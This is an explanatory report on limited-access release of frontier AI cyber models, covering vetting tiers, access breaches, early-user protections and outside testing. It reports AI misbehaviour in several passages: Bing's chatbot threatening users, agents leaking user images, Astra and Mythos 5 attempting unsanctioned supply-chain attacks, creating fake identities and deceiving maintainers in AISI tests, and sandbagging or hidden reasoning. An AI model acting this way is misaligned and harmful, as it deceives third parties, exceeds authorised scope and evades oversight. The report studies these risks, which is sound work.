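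Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic sets no target time for replying to applications. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) notes that they needed no new approval for the models they already used.

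OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal declarations (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Since 1 September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that a thief can't copy over the internet. Google checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct.

A company learns from these checks who the applicants are and what they have done before. The checks should stop a criminal who recently registered a fake business, but they are much less useful against a trusted employee who is later bribed. The company also relies mainly on the applicant's word for several of the security requirements.

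Strict vetting also limits what the company can learn. A certified tester will often notice when the model is wrong. A school's part-time IT administrator might install a bad fix because the model sounded confident, but he is unlikely to be among the first users.

### Which capabilities each tier unlocks

| Programme and tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
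| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general-purpose models |
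| Google: Fairwind | Governments and vetted organisations, for their internal security teams | A Gemini model for cyber defence and CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws |

Anthropic compared its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that with ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

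These results suggest that Defense Access prevents most complete attacks. They also mean that its users rarely see how the model behaves late in a long attack, so a few months without incidents in that tier would not show that Red Team Access was safe.

In OpenAI's system, much of the protection comes from the model's training. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue removed the safeguards outside the model that screen requests, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because Sol itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and gave to Daybreak Red customers, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI ran this test itself and measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers worked.

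A company that tests a specialised model with vetted users has to be careful about applying the results to its general-purpose model. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at some tasks but worse in a test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI said this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Anthropic avoids part of this problem because Mythos 5.2, its current restricted version for cybersecurity and biology, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards for broader release. If Mythos users find that the model misreads a certain kind of code, Fable probably does too. But they can't tell Anthropic much about whether Fable's safeguards work, because Mythos has fewer of them.

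OpenAI has reserved more access for Daybreak Red as its models have become more capable. When it was about to release Astra in September, it planned to give the model's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Daybreak Blue now reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Daybreak Red for the same reduction on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

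OpenAI set the strictest conditions for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November. An organisation with Daybreak Red can use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber without further approval, but it needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI must first verify the organisation's security arrangements.

### Usage limits and network restrictions

An approved organisation using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send its requests from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer. Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized tiers require outbound network controls, which limit the systems an organisation's machines can connect to. These controls are more useful when the model itself takes unintended actions, because it can reach fewer systems.

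OpenAI left some of these precautions to customers when it expanded Daybreak in August. It recommended running security work in a sandbox without access to the open internet, and strongly encouraged customers to use a tool that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. Trials that follow this advice will be safer but will reveal less about what the model does when it can reach live email and customer records.

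Both companies also restrict whom early users can serve. Anthropic approves members to work on their own organisation's systems, and requires a separate application for each service they want to offer customers. In one permitted arrangement, the member's staff operate the model and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to extend access to outside customers. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and services.

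In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that companies on its Enterprise plan could scan their own code with Mythos 5. They would get a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not ask the model to write an attack. The reasoning behind this limit is that a model is most dangerous when a user can steer it.

This is a good way to reach more defenders at lower risk and can produce plenty of evidence about whether the repairs work. But it can't show how the model responds to a user who argues with it, lies about who they are, or slowly changes the subject. A company that plans to give users direct access to the model still has to find that out.

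### How access limits have failed

The best-known failure began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since that day. One member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew partly from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup.

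Bloomberg based its report on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly built simple websites and did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the group's access.

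If Bloomberg's account is right, careful selection of the 50 partners did not keep the group out, because it came in through a contractor. Outside evaluators also need access, and each one is another possible way in. A company therefore has to secure evaluators' accounts as carefully as its customers', and cannot rely on a web address being hard to guess.

The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. A monitor for cyberattacks would have little to flag when someone builds a simple website. Checking who was logging in, and from where, might have worked better.

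Lindner concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. He gave no evidence for this, and the group had an insider's credentials, which a foreign spy might lack. Still, Anthropic would be unwise to assume that the group that talked to a reporter was the only one to get in.

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, 12 days into the hosted stage, and Stability AI could no longer shut anyone out. It already planned to publish the weights, so the leak mainly ended its control over access early. The same leak would be far worse for a company that never meant to publish.

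### Whether selection favours large firms and the seller

The early membership lists include many large American companies. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names 16 participants in OpenAI's programme in April, seven of them big American banks and investment firms such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Glasswing, so they had early access to restricted models from both companies.

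Some of these firms sell security products, and early access could help them build products that smaller rivals can't. Axios also observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers, when both companies were considering going public. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI released its own restricted cyber model about a week after Mythos Preview.

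Mythos Preview was expensive for Glasswing members, who paid $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (pieces it writes). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Divided equally among 200 members, the full $100 million would give each member $500,000, enough for four billion output tokens.

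Prices have since come down. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* lists $10 and $50 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, 68% less than the preview. In August Anthropic also set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source security.

Credits help volunteers who maintain widely used software and have no budget. They also get people used to Anthropic's models, and presumably cost the company less than their face value. It is hard to say how much of this is charity and how much is marketing.

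The companies' best argument for favouring large firms is that other people depend on those firms' software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a village clinic benefits from its next update without having used Mythos. The clinic benefits much less if it installs updates late or relies on custom software. By this reasoning, the case for early admission is weaker for banks than for software makers, because a bank's repairs mostly protect the bank and its customers.

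A head start is also temporary. In June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It also said that the main bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing software flaws rather than finding them. Epoch AI found that June had more than 3.5 times as many reports of serious flaws as any month before the Mythos announcement. If software maintainers are already overwhelmed, giving thousands more people the means to find flaws could add to their backlog.

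Critics can reply that attackers don't have to apply for anything. They can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and start work the same day, while a small testing firm waits weeks for Red Team Access. In August, Axios reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate security work.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. If they are far behind the restricted ones, the testing firm loses some time but faces weaker attacks. If they have nearly caught up, restricting the best models mainly slows defenders. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access helps with ordinary security work, so most of the remaining delay falls on people who need to write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers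 will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations.

### Letting someone else choose

One way to deal with the conflict of interest is to have a neutral body pick the early users instead of the seller, as a 2021 proposal for a staged release board suggested. Such a board could make the trial more representative by admitting users a company has little reason to invite, such as a rural hospital or a persistent critic. But to choose well, its members would need to know a lot about the model's dangers, often while those details were still secret. Many of the people with that knowledge work for the AI companies or their largest customers.

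A 2026 proposal would have regulators oversee access tiers. A regulator could require companies to publish their criteria, explain refusals and hear appeals. Currently, Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Government control would also create a conflict of interest, because governments want to use these models themselves. The US government has had a say in who gets GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's most permissive tier, and one of its intelligence agencies was reportedly among the first users of Mythos Preview. A regulator that answered to the same government would need enough independence to refuse that agency access, or to grant it to a foreign hospital that the government would rather exclude.

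## What early users are exposed to and how to protect them

Early users start using a model before its developer has finished testing it. The model may behave unexpectedly, or its safeguards may stop a job halfway. The developer may change what it does with users' data or close their accounts. These problems may also affect people outside the programme, such as an early user's customers.

### Behaviour that nobody has tested

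On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group and started a waiting list for everyone else. Within days, users published long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with it for entertainment. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

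The preview revealed a serious flaw within ten days, and Microsoft changed the product because of it. But the users who found the flaw had signed up to try a search engine, and few are likely to have expected threatening messages from it.

Closing the window protects users less from an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, than from a chatbot, because the agent may have sent an email before anyone reads what it wrote. When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser, some prompt injections still succeeded in the company's own tests. Early users need to know that before giving the agent access to an online bank account.

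### Safeguards that interrupt legitimate work

Two days before it began releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a user might be able to review a paused action and let the model continue. Through the API, the task would stop. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately intended, but did not estimate how often it would happen.

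Even a very low rate of false alarms can ruin long tasks. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a false alarm, a 20-step job has a 2% chance of stopping early and a 500-step job has a 39% chance. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight through the API may find in the morning that it stopped at 11 p.m.

Approved defenders have the same problem less often. OpenAI tells Daybreak members that its systems may still block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. This usually delays them by an hour or two. Such a delay could do much more harm to a hospital trying to get an attacker out of its network, so early users should keep another way of doing anything urgent.

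### What the company does with their data

Monitoring makes limited access safer, but it also lets the company see early users' work. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of its trusted-access programme by email that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models from 29 November, including sessions of people who had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. Business customers were exempt.

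This reversed an earlier assurance. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that individual members have to turn on extra account protection to join, and that this automatically turns off training on their data. So anyone who had joined with a personal account had been excluded from training.

Members were angry. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses. Their sessions may also contain clients' code or unpatched flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out such flaws, how long it would keep the sessions or whether its staff would read them.

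OpenAI then sent a second email promising an opt-out. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, told Johnson that members could continue to opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data it collected to prevent abuse of its models and would not train on defenders' work. That is a narrower use than in the original email, which gave the purpose as "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards". In early November, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* still described the rule without mentioning a Daybreak opt-out.

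Matin's distinction is sensible. A company that gives people access to a dangerous tool has good reason to check how they use it and to build better misuse detectors from what it sees. Members can accept both as conditions of access and still refuse to help train a model that will compete with them. To do so, they need separate settings for misuse detection and model training, which a company that means what Matin said could easily provide.

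Data that a company collects can also leak. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* reports that OpenAI's agents found 53 images from ChatGPT users in OpenAI's training data and posted them to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. OpenAI says it first strips names and contact details from such data, but that would do little to protect a security researcher, because the description of an unrepaired flaw usually identifies the product that has it.

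Early users can also give up their data by giving feedback. If someone who has opted out of training rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A programme that asks its members for feedback should warn them about this first.

### Losing the tool without warning

In August 2026, some people lost access to Daybreak Blue because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and apologised for what it called its own error. It invited people to reapply but did not guarantee they would regain access. Its verification system allowed no appeals, and support staff could not override a result.

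One member described the consequences in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. He had been approved for more than a month. After the fault, he verified again, as OpenAI had asked, and was found ineligible. Support told him it could not restore the old result or change the new one. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but it fits the policy OpenAI had published.

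OpenAI handled another withdrawal somewhat better. The October email also gave individuals about three weeks' notice that they would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November. According to Infobae, their API keys would keep working, but the model would go back to its usual refusals. That could be worse than an obvious failure, because a researcher's program that treats a refusal as "no flaw found" would start passing bad code as safe. Individuals could keep using Daybreak Blue through Codex, where the new data rule would apply, or move to a business account, which would be exempt.

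Users can lose access even when the company didn't choose to withdraw it, as when the US government's action led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. People may also plan around access that arrives late. When OpenAI released Astra to a limited group first, paying ChatGPT subscribers complained and Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Users who have already built something on a model have more to lose than those still waiting for it.

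### Unpaid testing under restrictive terms

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page that let anyone make videos with it. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They thought OpenAI wanted them mainly for publicity. About three hours later, OpenAI cut off access for all the early users. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool.

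OpenAI's reply is a reasonably good answer to the complaint about pay. Plenty of people would try a new video generator without being paid, and Anthropic's Glasswing members pay to use the model they are helping to assess. But the reply doesn't address the approval rule. A company that can choose which results the public sees will tend to choose the good ones, so its early users will look satisfied whether or not they are.

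The protest was also a security failure, since the artists gave strangers access to a tool that OpenAI had meant for a few hundred people. OpenAI was unlikely to predict this through vetting. People who feel badly treated are probably more willing to share their access, so fair terms may also help security.

### People who never agreed to take part

Early users often work for clients. OpenAI lets the partners that build its cyber models into products use them in client work too, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A retailer that hires a consultancy to check its website may therefore have a restricted model working on its systems without knowing which model it is or which tests remain unfinished. If staff review the work first, as in the arrangement Anthropic permits, a bad outcome is less likely, but the customer still has no choice about whether the model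 is used.

OpenAI requires Daybreak members to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Even a careful user can break this rule by accident. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, August 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise run by Irregular, one of its outside testing partners. Irregular meant to keep the exercise off the internet but set it up incorrectly, and the model broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. No early user was involved, but a small company trying out a new agent could easily make the same mistake, and would probably have less experience containing agents.

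Even when nobody misuses the model, software maintainers have to check and repair the flaws it finds. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, and Johnson reports that the owners received and patched them all. If each Linux flaw took four hours to check and repair, the work would take one person nearly two years full-time. Linux has many paid developers to share that work, but a small library may have only a volunteer who maintains it at weekends.

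The reports may at least be accurate. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects by the EU's cybersecurity agency and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws that various AI models found, and confirmed 95% of those 88. That leaves four or five false alarms, but the figure excludes reports that maintainers hadn't yet had time to assess.

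Users also remain at risk after the code is repaired, until they install the fix. OpenAI found a way to attack Brotli, a widely used compression tool, through a flaw whose cause the maintainers had fixed in the source code in February. They had not known that it was a security problem and had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Once they published the update and a record of the flaw, everyone who used Brotli had to install the new version before attackers learned to exploit the old one.

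Early users can take on some of this burden. When Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to look for flaws in MikroTik's router software, it tested the findings on real systems, coordinated the disclosure of six flaws with MikroTik, and confirmed that the repairs stopped the attacks it had seen. A programme could require its members to test their findings on real systems before reporting them, and could limit how many reports they send to one project in a week.

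### Why a small group does not guarantee small harm

Limiting a release to twenty early users instead of a million reduces some risks, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the expected harm from accidents. That harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the rate of harmful failures and the average loss from each one. The number of users affects it only by changing the number of tasks. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

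| Group and permissions | Tasks a month | Harmful failures | Average loss | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies; the model can change live systems | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1 million people; the model can only answer questions | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 20 companies; a person approves every change | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

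When agents have powerful permissions, the 20 companies have 10 harmful failures a month and the public has 1,000, but the companies lose 40 times as much money. The public does 100 times as many tasks, so at equal failure rates the companies lose more in total whenever their average failure costs over 100 times the public's average, or $5,000 here. An agent that takes an online shop offline for a day could easily cost more than that.

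Halving the small group, by removing ten companies, would reduce its expected loss to $1 million. Having a person approve every change would reduce it to $20,000, if approval stopped the worst actions and brought the average loss down to $2,000. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because approval takes time and people who approve hundreds of changes a day stop reading them. Even so, approval would have to fall far short of this estimate to reduce the expected loss by less than halving the group would.

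A few organisations can also do many tasks. NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's models in a month, according to OpenAI. At a million tokens per task, that would be 300,000 tasks, three times as many as the 20 companies in the example combined.

The calculation leaves out deliberate misuse, which is the main reason for vetting users. A million members of the public will include more criminals than 20 vetted companies. The calculation also relies on averages, and ten failures that average $200,000 could be nine that cost almost nothing and one that costs nearly $2 million, which might bankrupt a small firm. The developer also doesn't know the failure rate when the limited stage begins. If it is really 1 in 1,000, the 20 companies should expect to lose $20 million a month.

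### Terms that would protect early users

Seven terms would address most of these problems. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a useful one to compare against these terms because OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its programme works.

| Term | What OpenAI has published for Daybreak |
|---|---|
| Notice of which tests are unfinished | A statement before Astra's launch that red-teaming was continuing, without a list of tests or dates |
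| Consent | About a month's notice of the new data rule, and an opt-out promised after complaints |
| Restricted permissions at first | Administrators must switch on Daybreak for each API project; OpenAI recommends a sandbox |
| Incident reporting | A support route for blocked work |
| Freedom to publish criticism | Nothing in the troubleshooting or data-control pages |
| Liability | Nothing in the troubleshooting or data-control pages |
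| Notice before withdrawal | About three weeks for the API change, but no guaranteed minimum |

A notice of unfinished tests is useful only if people can learn from it what to avoid. A bank can't act on "Testing is ongoing", but if it reads "We have not finished testing whether hidden instructions in emails can make the model send files, and expect results on 12 March", it can keep the model away from its email until then. The company releasing the model has to make a list of unfinished tests for its own purposes anyway, although it may need to leave details that would help an attacker out of the notice.

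Companies should ask for consent to each use of the data separately, and ask again if they change the rules. Users should also be able to tell easily when the rules apply. Infobae reports that one Codex user asked on OpenAI's forum how to tell whether he was in a Daybreak session, and users can't meaningfully agree to a rule about sessions they can't identify. Early users should tell their own customers when an unfinished model will handle the customers' data or change their systems, and offer to do the work without it.

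OpenAI's project controls limit who in an organisation can use Daybreak but don't limit what the model can do once somebody switches it on. Anthropic's required network controls are stronger in that respect. A cautious programme would first let the model only read, then let it propose changes for a person to approve, and let it act alone only on systems the user can restore from a backup.

Early users and developers need to tell each other about incidents. OpenAI's troubleshooting page explains what to send when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but has no procedure for reporting that a model has deleted a customer's database. Someone at the developer also has to read the reports. Months before the Bing preview, a user in an earlier trial had complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, already calling itself Sydney, was rude. The developer should then warn other early users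 who might have the same problem, and any outsiders who were affected. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so it can evidently send such warnings on a large scale.

A company can fairly ask early users to keep unrepaired flaws and other people's data secret for a while, but it shouldn't be able to stop them from publishing a bad review. The simplest rule would let early users publish anything about the model's performance without approval, as long as they first give the company a set period to fix any security problem they mention. Such a rule would have removed much of the Sora artists' reason to protest.

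Liability is the hardest of these terms to get right. A refund of fees would cover almost none of a customer's $200,000 loss. But a developer that had to pay for every loss might admit only large firms with good lawyers and insurance, and users would have less reason to be careful. One fair division is for the developer to pay when the model does something that the agreed permissions should have prevented, and for the user to pay when the user grants permissions that the developer advised against. An agreement between the two would not bind an outsider whose website the model broke, so the programme's terms should also specify who pays that person first. The developer and the user can settle who bears the loss afterwards.

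A company must be able to cut off an attacker without notice. That reason doesn't apply when it withdraws access because it is reorganising its own account system, so it could then give 30 days' notice, let users export their work, and have a person review any decision a user disputes. A member who depends on the tool would also want to know who checks Anthropic's judgement when it withdraws access at its sole discretion.

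## Keeping outside testing going after launch

Early users have little reason to look for a model's most dangerous abilities, so outside testers have to do it. Their tests often take longer than a developer is willing to delay the launch. If they stop testing at launch, the limited release adds little to what the developer already knew about the most serious risks.

### What testers need that early users lack

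When a model refuses a tester's request to plan an attack on a network, the tester learns that the refusal worked that time, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. That ability will matter if someone later finds a jailbreak. Testers therefore ask for versions with fewer safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks tried it both with and without its safeguards. Comparing the two shows how much the developer is relying on the safeguards.

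Testers also need the model's reasoning text. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly (sandbagging), and would then look harmless from its answers alone. OpenAI gave several GPT-5 testers the reasoning text to check for sandbagging. The text is less reliable with a model like Astra, which can sometimes keep incriminating reasoning out of it, but testers have even less evidence without it.

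Usage records become available only after launch. In a laboratory, a tester can measure how often a classifier misses an attack, but not how many customers are attempting attacks or how often the classifier blocks legitimate users such as nurses. The company can count both from the usage records. It shouldn't hand over early users' conversations, but it could let the tester run searches on its servers and take away only the totals.

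The fourth need is time. METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and had to finish testing it by 9 September, according to miclchen. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

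Finally, testers need the right to publish their results. Otherwise the only other party who knows that a test went badly may be the developer, which wants to widen access.

### How deep the access should go

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that a company that says "external experts tested our model" must also say what the experts could see.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
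|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch off classifiers | Its instructions and tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see how probable it considered each word | Also the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
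| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and test the classifiers separately | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can also see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

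Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in ability. They think AL3 might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. A limited release that will widen only if outside tests go well is such a case, so it arguably calls for AL3, the deepest access. But as of January 2026 they had found no case of outsiders trying AL3's methods on a model whose weights the developer kept private, though they considered AL2 "clearly within reach".

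Companies have some reason to hesitate over giving testers deep access. A tester could leak a safeguard's weaknesses, work out details of the model's design, or carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers, accounts can expire automatically, and each tester's access can be limited to what the job requires. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, but they take staff time that a company preparing a launch may not have.

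The levels cover tests of dangerous abilities, so they leave out usage records. A company could meet AL3 in full without telling its testers how customers were using the model.

### What the EU code requires once a model is on the market

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) has separate rules for outside evaluators before and after a model reaches the market. A preview for European companies would very probably count as reaching the market.

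Before then, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. A company may skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks can be no more than negligibly higher than the earlier model's, so a new frontier model will rarely qualify. The company may also skip the tests if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

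Once the model is on the market, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version available, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning text of both if it exists. The exception for similarly safe models still applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train on the evaluators' work without permission, or retaliate against them for testing and publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or using their findings to make threats.

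A company can delay publication for at most 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Google opened Argon to paying customers after two weeks. A company could therefore comply with the limit and still end its limited-access stage a month before the public learned what an evaluator had found.

These rules are stronger than most voluntary promises, but they leave much unspecified. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or how long they keep their access. Evaluators have no right to usage records. The code mentions deeper forms of access for earlier tests, such as examining the model's internal workings, but the rules for later tests don't include them. The company doesn't have to answer each finding, but it must use what it learns from monitoring to judge whether the risks are still acceptable, and restrict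 or withdraw the model if they are not.

### What outsiders tested, and when

"Testing continued after launch" can mean that testers were still running tests or only that they were still writing up their results. The 2026 cases include both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results on Mythos Preview in April, after Anthropic announced the model on the 7th. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not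 say whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

In May AISI reported on a newer version of the same model, also called Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Anyone who relied on the April result in June would probably have underestimated the newer version.

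OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and on 28 September AISI published findings from tests on a pre-release version. AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with outside software that the target relies on.

Some of this was public on launch day. The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, already described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. The launch announcement left out those tests and reported OpenAI's own finding that Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing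 no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Irregular tested GPT-6 Cyber before its limited release on 5 November. Testing before release is right for a model built to exploit software flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone independent will test the model again as OpenAI extends it to more customers.

| Tester and model | First outside users or launch | What came afterwards |
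|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview | 7 April | Publication; AISI gave no dates for the tests |
| AISI, newer Mythos Preview | 7 April for the first version | Publication, and probably the testing |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Before the tests of 25–28 July | Testing and publication |
| AISI, Astra | 3 September | Publication of tests on a pre-release version |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | The testing came before |

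AISI's tests in July are the clearest case of testing after launch, and they went wrong. AISI set Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to attack simulated networks with some safety filters off. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. Willison reports that in 122 attempts, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to trick people who maintain open-source software.

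None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real harm. It told the public within about a week of the last run, helped GitHub clean up and notified the users the models had contacted. AISI described its security changes on 1 October and published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. People learned something from the episode that a sealed test might have missed, but the maintainers the models approached had not agreed to help.

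### How testing programmes fail

Access can run out before outside testers finish. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because its experiments would have taken too long. If Anthropic had given it the code's usual 20 business days, starting with the second version, Apollo would have had until around 20 February. Anthropic could still have launched on 5 February and had an assessment 15 days later. Apollo might have needed longer, but an agreement to continue testing after launch would at least have made the launch date less important.

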